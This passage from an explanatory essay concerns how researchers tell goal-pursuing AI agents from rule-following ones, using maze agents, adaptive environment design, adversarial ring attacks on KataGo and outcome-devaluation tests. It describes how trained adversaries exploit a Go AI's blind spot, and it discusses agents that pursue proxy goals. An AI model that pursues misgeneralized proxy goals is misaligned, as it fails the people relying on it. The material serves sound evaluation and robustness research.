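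Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with regions of side 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights for steps to the cheese and for distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The weight for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Networks trained with regions of side 1 or 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

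There is also direct evidence that walking distance matters. When Mini and colleagues edited a maze to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese.

### Two readings of the mouse's choices

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals that depend on context. On this reading, seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of cheese, and does so more strongly near the corner because that is where cheese brought reward in training. Shard theory describes behaviour this way. The view is close to the heuristic account, though each pursuit may still involve finding a route.

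The other reading is that the mouse has one fixed set of preferences and a poor sense of distance. Suppose the cheese is worth V_C and the corner V_K, and each step of distance multiplies the value by a discount γ below 1. The mouse judges the distances to be L_C and L_K, and its judgement mixes the number of steps with the straight-line distance because the latter is easier to read off an image. It then prefers the cheese when

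$$\ln\frac{V_C}{V_K} + (L_K - L_C)\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} > 0$$

This explains why both distances to the cheese count against it. Since L_K has the same weight as L_C with the opposite sign, it also predicts that moving the corner farther away should favour the cheese as much as moving the cheese farther away counts against it.

The evidence on that prediction is mixed. On their own, the distances from the decision square to the corner predicted no better than always guessing "cheese". This is weak evidence against the prediction, because a feature can change the odds without making "corner" the better guess. In the first regression, published in the earlier post, a greater distance from the decision square to the corner region favoured the cheese once the other features were included. A reader commented that a mouse that avoids long walks would behave this way. The team had expected the opposite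 sign and later dismissed the effect as a statistical artefact, because the sign flips depending on which other features are included. But a real effect can also flip sign this way if another feature hides it.

The formula has no term for the strongest feature, the distance from cheese to corner. Including it means assuming that the mouse values cheese less the farther it lies from the corner. That is conceivable, since the mouse never earned reward for cheese elsewhere and might not treat it as the same thing. But every such condition makes the goal more complicated, and a goal with enough conditions can fit any behaviour.

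The training discount is another difficulty for the fixed-preference reading. Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999, so cheese 40 steps away loses only 4% of its value. A mouse that discounted at this rate would hardly ever give up cheese because of a long walk, so the fixed-preference reading requires a much steeper discount than the one used in training.

A better test would separately measure how the mouse judges distance. The experimenter could put two pieces of cheese in a maze, equally far from the corner and at equal straight-line distances from the decision square, but with walking routes of different lengths. Both pieces have the same value, so the mouse's choice would depend only on how it judges distance. Repeating this with other distances would give an estimate of how the mouse weighs walking distance against straight-line distance.

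The experimenter would then leave the cheese where it is and lengthen only the route to the corner. If the mouse has fixed preferences, it should choose the cheese more often, by the amount the two-cheese trials predict. If nearby cheese triggers its pursuit, a longer route to the corner should make little difference. The corner might also have a trigger that weakens with distance, but then there would be no reason to expect the size of the change to match the prediction. Mazes with two pieces of cheese are unlike anything in training, so if the mouse behaves erratically in them, the question would remain open. Since the weight for straight-line distance varied between the 13 networks, the experimenter would have to run both tests on each network separately.

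## Searching for situations where the accounts disagree

A decorrelation test separates features that the experimenter has listed in advance, and the list may be incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek set out to compare colour with shape, but some of their agents followed the green channel of the image. An experimenter who doesn't trust the list can instead search for environments where the remaining candidates would behave differently, or where the system does badly.

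### Choosing the next environment

Amin and Singh choose environments by how much they would reveal. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Collect every reward function that fits the agent's behaviour in all environments so far.
2. For each environment that could come next, work out how an agent with any of these rewards might behave there.
3. Find the behaviour that would rule out the fewest rewards, and pick the environment in which even that behaviour rules out the most.
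4. Watch the agent there, discard the rewards that no longer fit, and start again.

Step 3 is cautious, since it goes by the least informative result an environment could give, not by the average one.

If the experimenter can choose where each action leads, a more direct method needs very few environments. To find the state the agent values most, she pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in each state or move to its partner. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment eliminates half the remaining states. She finds the least valued state the same way. In each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and each choice halves the range in which that state's value can lie. With 100 states and a precision of 1% of the range, this takes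 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 environments, and doubling the number of states adds only two more. However, the experimenter must know what the agent would do in every state, including states it rarely visits.

Usually the experimenter has less freedom. Someone who builds mazes can add and remove walls, but cannot make a step in one corner end in the opposite one. For such cases, Amin and Singh prove a guarantee for the four-step procedure. Suppose the best possible strategy could be sure of ruling out a certain volume of rewards with n environments. The procedure comes within ε of that volume V* after

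$$n \ln\frac{V^*}{\varepsilon}$$

environments. To get within 1% of what the best strategy achieves with five environments, it needs about 23. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never rules out more rewards late in the sequence than it would have ruled out earlier.

In simulated grids of 100 squares, the procedure left an average error of 0.27 on the worst-judged square after 25 mazes. With mazes drawn at random, the average error never fell below 0.97 and seemed to stop improving. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as missing a reward of 1 entirely. The procedure reached that error after 16 mazes, although it only approximated step 3 by comparing 10 sampled mazes each time.

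### Adding a policy that has no reward

All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally for some fixed reward. A system that runs on rules will eventually behave in a way that eliminates every reward except a constant one, which fits any behavior. But a goal-based system that makes one mistake produces the same result, because the procedure makes no allowance for mistakes. An output of zero reward everywhere is also weak evidence that a system has no goal. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the last step selects one reward from those that still fit. When they set its preference for simple rewards too high, it began to return zero everywhere, although the agents did have rewards.

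The remedy is to include heuristic policies among the candidates, and this changes which environments are worth building. In the maze example, the candidates could be the cheese, corner and up-right policies, all equally likely and none making mistakes. The value of a maze is the average number of bits its result provides, where one bit halves the set of candidates.

| Maze | Only cheese and corner policies listed | Up-right policy listed too |
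|---|---|---|
| Cheese at the lower left, familiar layout | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| Cheese at the top right, unfamiliar detours | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Cheese at the lower left by a familiar route, unfamiliar detours on the way to the top right | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

An experimenter who lists only goals has no reason to build the second maze or to prefer the third to the first. Once the up-right policy is on the list, the third maze is clearly the best, because one candidate goes to the lower left there, one reaches the top right and one gets stuck.

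The calculation needs a prediction for every candidate, and predictions are hard to make for a heuristic policy. Nobody knows in advance which exceptions a network has learned, or therefore which detours are unfamiliar to it. The alternative is to run the system itself in many environments and search for the ones where it fails.

### An adversary that builds levels

Regret-based environment design automates such a search during training. A program called the adversary looks for levels where the system has high regret, meaning its reward falls far short of the best achievable. The system then trains on those levels, and the adversary has to find new ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applied this method to proxy goals. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy is suboptimal for the intended objective. If the intended objective is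 to reach the cheese in a maze and the proxy is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is not distinguishing, but nearly every maze with reachable cheese elsewhere is.

The first of the study's two theorems concerns ordinary training for the highest average reward, on a scale where the best possible total is 1. If distinguishing levels make up 1% of training, a policy that does as badly as possible on them but optimally elsewhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore end with a policy that perfectly pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not which near-optimal policy training will find.

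The second theorem concerns training that minimises the worst-case regret. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and in any mixture of levels it could meet later. Nobody has to name the proxy, but the reward has to be correct even in odd levels, and the adversary has to be able to produce the levels that matter.

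The study used three games on a 13 by 13 grid. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and in the second, it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. In the dish game, the study encoded the dish in six input channels and the cheese in one, to encourage the network to follow the dish. The adversary stores levels with high regret, replays them, and replaces them when it samples levels with higher regret. A more flexible version also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall.

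With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents followed the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% had greatly reduced the problem, so the threshold varies between games. All the regret-based methods avoided the proxy in the corner game at 1%. The version with edits, given the exact regret, avoided it in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese.

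The weak point was estimating the regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward in a level. In simple mazes, a program can find this by computing the shortest route, but elsewhere it must be estimated. The study used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in the level. In keys and chests, this estimate was too low because an agent rarely does well by luck in levels with few chests. The more flexible adversary then did worse than random levels.

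### From training method to probe

The study's adversary was designed to prevent goal misgeneralization, but a tester can also use one to examine a finished system by freezing the policy and letting the adversary keep searching for levels. Regret is a better target than low reward, because every policy gets low reward on a level whose cheese is behind solid walls. Such a level has zero regret, so a search for high regret excludes it.

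The tester cannot estimate regret by comparing the policy's best result with its usual one, as the study did in its less compute-intensive version. A frozen policy that always ignores the cheese in some maze never earns any reward there, so both results are zero and so is its estimated regret. The search would miss the consistent failures she is looking for. She needs an outside standard, such as a route-finding program or a second agent trained on the same levels.

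She can then compute regret for several goals at once. If regret is high for the cheese and low for the corner, the mouse is behaving as a corner-seeker would. Levels with high regret for every goal on her list are useful for choosing between the two accounts, since no listed goal describes the behaviour there. To display such results, the study used 122 mazes that differed only in the cheese's position, and coloured each square by the reward the policy earned when the cheese was there. A map like this shows how widespread a failure is, whereas a single striking maze might be a fluke.

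### Rings of stones

In a two-player game, an opponent can search for situations where the accounts disagree. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo has a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it uses both to search possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and with a few thousand visits KataGo is much stronger than any human.

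Wang and colleagues trained an adversary entirely on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It first learned to get KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still matter, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

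Training a new adversary against the repaired program took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and produced a different attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo's stones now form a ring, and KataGo lets them be captured despite many chances to save them. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but it loses to amateurs.

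For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations in two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the ring in only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which should make it practically unbeatable.

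### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still using a ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, a program and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local procedure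 for judging whether a group is safe, and that this procedure fails on large groups. Such a procedure might pass a running count of free points from stone to stone. This works for a branching chain, but if the chain closes into a ring, the same points are counted again.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 97.3% |
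| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | Original ring attack | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | Original ring attack | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Two-stone gift | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | New ring attack | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Freshly trained ring attack | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Freshly trained ring attack | 4% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring attack from the last round | 42% |
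| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Adapted ring attack | 78% |

The results at 1 million and 10 million visits rest on 50 games each, so the drop between them may be chance, but the overall decline from 97.3% is not. Each defence made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness. The transformer also lost games, which shows that the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that only plays against itself seldom meets an opponent that reasons differently. They also note that defending against a known attack took relatively little computation. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

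In the two-stone gift, which involves no ring, the adversary leads KataGo to give away two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from taking a stone back.

### A rule, a gap in skill or a false belief

Enough searching will make almost any system fail. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. So a failure found by an adversary does not by itself count against the goal-based account. The system may be following a rule that stopped working, it may have a goal but lack the skill to reach it, or it may have both the goal and the skill but act on a false belief. KataGo's designers gave it a search that compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win, so with search it fits the goal-based account, yet it repeatedly falls into the same trap.

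Researchers can check whether the failure is systematic. A player who lacks skill makes mistakes in all kinds of hard positions and mostly loses to stronger players. KataGo loses to an opponent that amateurs beat, in positions that share one shape. A general lack of skill is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a faulty rule and a false belief would explain the pattern equally well.

More search time helps to separate heuristics from short-sighted planning. A program that fails because it looks too few moves ahead should recover when it looks further. The nine-round program recovered against the freshly trained attack, whose success fell from 81% to 4% when the program used eight times as many visits. Against the original attack, KataGo still lost most games with about 2,400 times as many visits. Its search scores future positions with the network's own estimates, so the error in those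 estimates persists until the search reaches the capture itself. This test can't be used on many systems, including the mouse and the CoinRun agent, which choose each move in a single pass through the network and have no search to extend.

If a system forecasts its own success, those forecasts can help show whether it is pursuing a goal. A goal-based system that fails because of a false belief should forecast success right up to the mistake, as KataGo does. If a system forecasts that a move will fail and makes it anyway when a better one is available, the forecast is probably not guiding its choice. This happened in CoinRun, where the critic gave the highest value to the end wall but the actor ran through it. So the tester first needs to establish that the forecasts affect the system's actions, which in KataGo they do by design.

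Finally, one can correct the error in a few cases and see how far the correction spreads. Someone who learns that a ring of stones can be captured will look out for rings of every size. Tseng and colleagues report that the variants of the attack hardly differ in difficulty for humans, whereas the networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on but lost to slightly different ones. This is what we would expect if the networks had learned a set of exceptions. KataGo thus seems to pursue a win using estimates that are themselves heuristic, at least for rings. The two-stone gift is even harder to explain by a mistaken belief about the rules, because KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as an input, and the gift would gain nothing even if the rule did not exist.

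The same check works on a mouse that gets stuck in a maze an adversary has found. The tester briefly trains a copy of the mouse on a few mazes with that kind of detour, then tries it on detours of other shapes and lengths. If it handles those too, it probably already had a general way of finding routes that needed only a small correction. If it improves only on the shapes it practised, it more likely learned exceptions, though the training may also have been too short for a general skill to develop.

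## Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists test for goals with a method called outcome devaluation. They change how much an outcome is worth to an animal, without changing the environment, and watch whether the behaviour that used to earn the outcome also changes. Adams and Dickinson (1981), for example, gave rats an aversion to the taste of a food the rats had worked for.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the usual version of this experiment. A rat learns to press a left lever for pellets of one flavour and a right lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats one of the flavours. The rat then gets the levers back, but neither delivers any pellets. A goal-directed rat expects a particular flavour from each lever, so it presses less on the lever for the flavour that was paired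 with illness. A habitual rat presses because pressing produced pellets in the past. Since the illness didn't follow a lever press, it presses both levers as before.

The test withholds pellets because otherwise even a habitual rat would soon learn that one lever now brings something nasty. It includes a second lever because the illness, or the lack of pellets, may make the rat press less in general, so only a difference in pressing between the levers is evidence that the outcome's value matters.

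The experimenter also has to check that the outcome lost its value. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) ran a human version of the experiment with 18 men who had been asked to fast for six hours. The men learned which pictures brought chocolate milk and which brought tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they had had enough, and chose between the pictures again without getting either drink. Two men refused to eat more but still found the food as pleasant as before. Friedel and colleagues excluded both, because someone who still likes a food has no reason to stop choosing it.

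### How practice changes the result

After moderate training, rats usually press less for the devalued food. After extensive training they may keep pressing, which psychologists take as a sign that a goal-directed action has become a habit. Akam and colleagues say this happens only under appropriate conditions. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) lists other influences that make habits dominant, including stress and a weaker link between the action and its outcome.

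The effect of practice is less dependable in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people through overtraining. The test is therefore still needed, because the amount of training cannot show whether behavior is habitual. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents for 200 million steps, but that alone does not make them habitual. Such long training is a reason to save copies of a network at several points and test each one.

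An animal that keeps pressing a lever after the outcome is devalued may have a strong habit, or it may not know well which lever earns which outcome. Gillan and colleagues point out that devaluation cannot distinguish these explanations, even when the result is clear.

### The two-step task

Devaluation yields little data per subject because the outcome loses its value only once. Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task that tests for planning on every trial. A participant first chooses A or B. Option A usually leads to state a and option B to state b, but on 30% of trials the destinations swap. In each state the participant chooses between two more options, which pay out with probabilities that drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

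Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in state b through a rare transition, and gets a reward. A planner learns that state b is good and chooses B next time, since B usually leads there. A learner that repeats whatever was rewarded chooses A again. Over many trials, reward makes this learner more likely to repeat its first choice whatever the transition was. It makes the planner more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition, but less likely after a rare one.

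People who play this game show both patterns at once. This fits the long-standing view, summarised in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), that goal-directed and habitual control are two ends of a spectrum.

### Strategies that imitate planning

Akam and colleagues simulated several kinds of learner on the task to find out what else could produce the planner's pattern. In the original version, planning made almost no difference to reward. The planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the simple learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. Researchers who work with animals therefore want a version in which good choices matter more. In the version that Akam and colleagues studied, common transitions occur 80% of the time and each state has one option. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two states swap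 these probabilities at intervals. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials in this version and the simple learner on 59.4%.

The new version created a problem, because the simple learner now showed the planner's pattern too. Suppose a learner picks the better option half the time. The better option leads to a rewarded common transition with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the worse option does so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After a rewarded common transition, the odds are therefore 4 to 1 that the learner picked the better option. The odds are the same after an unrewarded rare transition, and 1 to 4 after the other two kinds of trial. When a simple learner picks the better option, it has usually already learned to value that option highly, so it is likely to pick it again. It therefore repeats its choice more often after the same kinds of trial as a planner does. Akam and colleagues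 confirmed that adding a predictor to the analysis for whether the choice was the better one removes this false sign of planning.

Two other strategies pass even the corrected analysis. One, called reward-as-cue, treats the last trial as a signal for the next choice. It learns by trial and error which option brings reward after each combination of state and result, and ends up with four fixed rules. The table shows what each learner tends to do after choosing A.

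| Last trial | Planner | Repeats what was rewarded | Reward-as-cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to a, reward | A | A | A |
| Common transition to a, no reward | B | B | B |
| Rare transition to b, reward | B | A | B |
| Rare transition to b, no reward | A | B | A |

The rule-follower makes the same choices as the planner throughout, without predicting where A or B leads. The other strategy keeps a running estimate of which state gives more reward and has a fixed response for each case. Both strategies get more reward than the simple learner, so a well-practised animal has an incentive to learn them, and Akam and colleagues think they could in principle also appear in the original version.

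The strategies work because the task always has the same structure. If option A began to lead mostly to state b, a planner that knew of the change would swap its choices at once, but a learner using the four rules would choose wrongly until it had learned new ones.

### A planner on autopilot

A planner can also be mistaken for a simple learner. Dezfouli and Balleine argue that a habit is a stored sequence of actions that a person selects as a unit and then runs without checking where each step leads. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain how this can cause the mistake. Suppose a participant decides in advance on "left, then left", passes through the unexpected state on a rare transition, and gets a reward. Because she wasn't checking, she learns only that "left, then left" led to a reward. She repeats the sequence, as a learner without a plan would,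 although she chose it by comparing where the available sequences would lead.

This explanation depends on the original task having only two endings, reward and no reward. Morris and Cushman replaced these with payoffs from −5 to 5, which made it more natural to think of each path as ending in its own place with its own value. In their simulations, planning whole sequences could no longer produce the simple learner's pattern. Their participants still showed that pattern for single actions, and also showed signs of planning whole sequences.

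Something similar could happen with an AI agent that writes a script of ten commands and runs it without reading the intermediate results. It would ignore surprises along the way, however carefully it had planned the script, so a tester should let it choose again after every step.

### Both tests in the same people

Gillan and colleagues gave 90 people both tests. The participants played two versions of the two-step task side by side, one for gold coins and one for silver, each worth 25 cents. Every choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, they learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn nothing. They then played 20 trials without seeing the results. In these trials, a goal-directed participant should stop paying for choices in the devalued game.

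The analysis gave each influence on the participants' choices a weight. The weight for the planner's pattern was 0.08 for the average participant and rose by 0.10 with every standard deviation of sensitivity to devaluation. It was therefore 0.18 for someone one standard deviation above the average and −0.02, which is no sign of planning, for someone one standard deviation below. The weight for repeating rewarded choices was 0.68 and hardly varied with sensitivity. So people who planned during training were less likely to act out of habit later, and a strong tendency to repeat rewarded choices made little difference.

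This also counts somewhat against the idea that reward-as-cue rules produced the planner's pattern in these participants. Nobody saw any results during the final trials, so a rule that responds to the last reward would not have led anyone to stop. The two tests may be correlated because attentive people do better on both, although Gillan and colleagues did adjust for how often participants had failed a comprehension check. Friedel and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the two tests, but their comparison included at most 14 of their 18 men.

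### Three learners, three changes

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe a third kind of learner between the planner and the simple one. It stores, for each state, how often it expects to visit every other state if it goes on behaving as usual, with later visits counting for less. It also stores the reward of each state separately. The value of a state s is then

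$$V(s)=\sum_{\tilde s} M(s,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s)$$

where M is the table of expected visits and R the reward. This learner never works through a route step by step, but it does represent outcomes and how much they are worth.

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses a small building in which the differences are easy to calculate. The lobby opens onto rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which contains $50. Suppose room 3 also has a door to an empty room 7. After training, all three learners choose room 2 from the lobby, and in room 3 they take the door to room 5.

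The learners store different things. The planner knows which room leads to which and what each room contains. The learner with stored predictions knows that room 1 is followed by rooms 3 and 5 and room 2 by rooms 4 and 6, and also what each room contains. The learner with stored action values knows only that room 1 is worth 10 and room 2 is worth 50. (All the money lies equally far from the lobby, so discounting makes no difference.)

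Now the experimenter changes something and lets each learner experience only the rooms where the change took place:

- **The outcome's value:** Room 5 now contains $100. The planner follows the route from room 1 and finds 100 at the end of it. The learner with stored predictions expects to reach room 5 from room 1 and multiplies that by the new value, which also gives 100. Both switch to room 1. The stored action values are still 10 and 50, so the last learner stays with room 2.
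- **The route:** Room 3 now leads to room 6 in place of room 5, and room 4 leads to room 5. The planner puts the new links together, gets 50 for room 1 and 10 for room 2, and switches. The stored predictions for rooms 1 and 2 still contain the old destinations, so they give 10 and 50, as do the stored action values.
- **The best later choice:** Room 7 now contains $100. The planner sees that it could turn off in room 3 and switches. The stored predictions assume that the learner will go on taking the door to room 5, so room 1 still comes out at 10. The stored action values have not changed either.

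| Learner | New value in room 5 | New route from rooms 3 and 4 | Money in room 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Room 1 (correct) | Room 1 (correct) | Room 1 (correct) |
| Stored predictions of future states | Room 1 (correct) | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| Stored action values | Room 2 | Room 2 | Room 2 |

The lobby has only two choices, so no single change separates all three learners. Changing the value singles out the learner with stored action values, and changing the route singles out the planner, so an experimenter needs both. Putting money in room 7 divides the learners the same way as changing the route.

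Outcome devaluation belongs in the first column, with the value going down instead of up. A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food may therefore be relying on stored predictions and be unable to plan a new route. Such a rat meets part of the goal-based account, because its choices depend on an outcome it represents, but its predictions of where its actions lead go out of date as soon as the route changes.

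The entries assume that the learners do not rehearse between the change and the test. A learner that practises imaginary trips through the building during that time can update its stored values and pass every test. Stored action values are also not the only model of a habit. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents*, newer accounts trace habits to repetition itself.

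### Getting the change into a network

A rat can learn between training and test that a food is bad for it. The network that controls the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' maze can't, because its weights are frozen after training and it has no memory. If the experimenter decides that cheese is now worth nothing, the network still receives the same images and does the same thing, whether it plans or not. The change has to reach the network through its input, its memory or further training, and each of these can spoil the test in a different way.

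The experimenter can signal the change through the input, by marking the worthless cheese in the image or telling a language model that an outcome no longer counts. The network can use such a signal only if it learned in training what the signal means. In that case, it may have learned a rule such as "avoid marked cheese", which takes no planning to follow. A network that has never seen the mark may change its behaviour just because the image looks strange. The wording of a text announcement can also sway a language model.

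**Memory.** An agent that keeps a record of the episode, or a language model with its earlier steps in context, can find out for itself that an outcome has lost its value. The test must then take place while that record is still available, so it can't be run in a new conversation. A negative result is hard to interpret. If values never changed within a training episode, the agent had no reason to learn to track such changes, and it may fail the test even though it plans well with fixed values.

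**Further training.** The experimenter can resume training with the new value and then freeze the weights again. This comes closest to what happens to the rat, and researchers have tried it on neural agents.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, used environments with two targets, worth 4 and 2. Once the agents had learned to head for the first target from most places, the researchers cut its value to 1 and trained the agents only inside a zone around it, which they could not leave until the episode ended. The agents then started from anywhere in the environment. An agent that can work out the consequences of the change should head for the other target, which it has not seen since.

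Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet, which is designed to plan, and DreamerV2, a later method based on similar ideas, on a task in which a jointed arm has to touch a target. Neither adapted when the researchers lowered the reward at one target. Both methods train on a store of past experience. When the store kept its old data, DreamerV2 went on overestimating the reward at that target. When the researchers cleared the store, it learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rest of the environment. PlaNet's results were similar. An earlier paper, *The LoCA Regret* (2020), had found that MuZero, another planning method, adapted better than a method without a model but still fell well short of ideal planning.

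An agent built to plan can fail a devaluation test because the extra training damaged its world model. Wan and colleagues could detect this damage because DreamerV2 has a separate component that predicts reward. In an ordinary policy network, the same failure would look like a habit.

Their experiments with small tables in place of networks show that slight differences in how a learner plans can determine whether it adapts. Three learners planned with a learned model and did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. It revised the value of a randomly chosen state at every step, so the effects of the change reached all states. Another revised only the value of the state it was in, so its revisions never got beyond the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead assuming it would behave as before, much like the learner with stored predictions in the building.

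A learner with no model earned more after the change than the two planners that failed. It kept walking to the first target and collecting a reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A tester should therefore record where an agent goes as well as how much it earns.

These results suggest a design for a maze mouse. Train it in mazes that contain both a piece of cheese and a nut, each worth 10, until it goes to whichever is nearer. Make two copies. One copy trains on short runs that start next to the food, with cheese still worth 10 but a nut now costing 10. The other copy does the same short runs with both foods at their old value, to show what the extra training does by itself. Then freeze both copies and place them far from the food, with the nut nearer. If the control copy still goes to the nut, four results are possible for the devalued copy:

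| Behaviour of the devalued copy | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Heads for the cheese from the start | The nut's new value affects choices made far away from it |
| Walks to the nut and stops just short | It avoids nuts, but its route does not depend on their value |
| Walks to the nut and eats it | The devaluation failed |
| Wanders | The extra training damaged the network |

Even the first result doesn't prove that the mouse plans. If all its rules about nuts depend on one internal nut detector, training next to nuts could weaken all of them at once. The tester would therefore also have to change a route, for instance by making a coloured square that used to carry the mouse to the cheese carry it to the nut instead. The devalued copy would learn this in short runs that start beside the square. A planner should then avoid the square from a distance too.

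### Devaluation for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for language-model agents while discussing when such agents can serve as models of psychiatric conditions. Two identical copies of an agent learn through reward to give certain responses to certain cues, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by telling the agent or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, and tests both copies without feedback.

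In the silent version, the separate phase has to present the outcome without the response, just as the rat fell ill away from the levers. If the agent still gives the old response during that phase and gets nothing for it, it learns that the response no longer earns a reward, and even a pure habit would fade. The outcome must therefore be something the agent can observe apart from its reward, such as a silver token that it can later exchange for points.

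The proposal also addresses the ambiguity that Gillan and colleagues noted, between a strong habit and a weak grasp of outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber derive different predictions for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent ignores devaluation | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
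| Knowledge of which response earns what | Impaired | Intact |
| Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response | Still ignores devaluation | Responds to devaluation again |

They rely mainly on the last row, because a language model has read a great deal about habits and could produce the first two patterns by imitating that text. To check for this, they would ask other models to predict the result from a description of the experiment, and give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the trained agent's history. If the predictions are right, or the untrained copy behaves like the trained one, the behaviour does not show whether a habit formed. Silencing is possible only if researchers can separate the agent's habit pathway from the rest of the agent. They report no experimental results.

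The nearest published tests on language models describe the task in text instead of training the model on it. Momennejad and colleagues described buildings like the one above to eight models from 2023, including GPT-4, then changed the money or the doors and asked which room would earn the most. The models did well only on simpler tasks, where remembering a route was enough. Elsewhere they invented connections or went in loops. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models with more than about ten billion parameters can infer relations that nobody stated. The models mostly stored relations as links between pairs and combined the links afterwards. If they treat rooms the same way, a changed door should change their answer, as it does for the planner.

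But a correct answer in such a test shows only that a model can calculate with values when the question states the goal, not that its own trained behaviour depends on what an outcome is worth. An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes a little closer to testing that. An agent in a grid could take either of two equally short paths, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The agent succeeded every time in a related grid where the key opened a door, but the useless key still influenced it. The paper conjectures that the agent associates keys with progress in games.

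The key never had any value in that grid, so this was not a devaluation test. An experimenter could make it one by letting the agent fetch the key and open the door several times, then showing it that the door is now open and placing the key at the end of a detour. An agent that fetches the key only to get through the door should leave it there.

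## Telling inability from the absence of a goal

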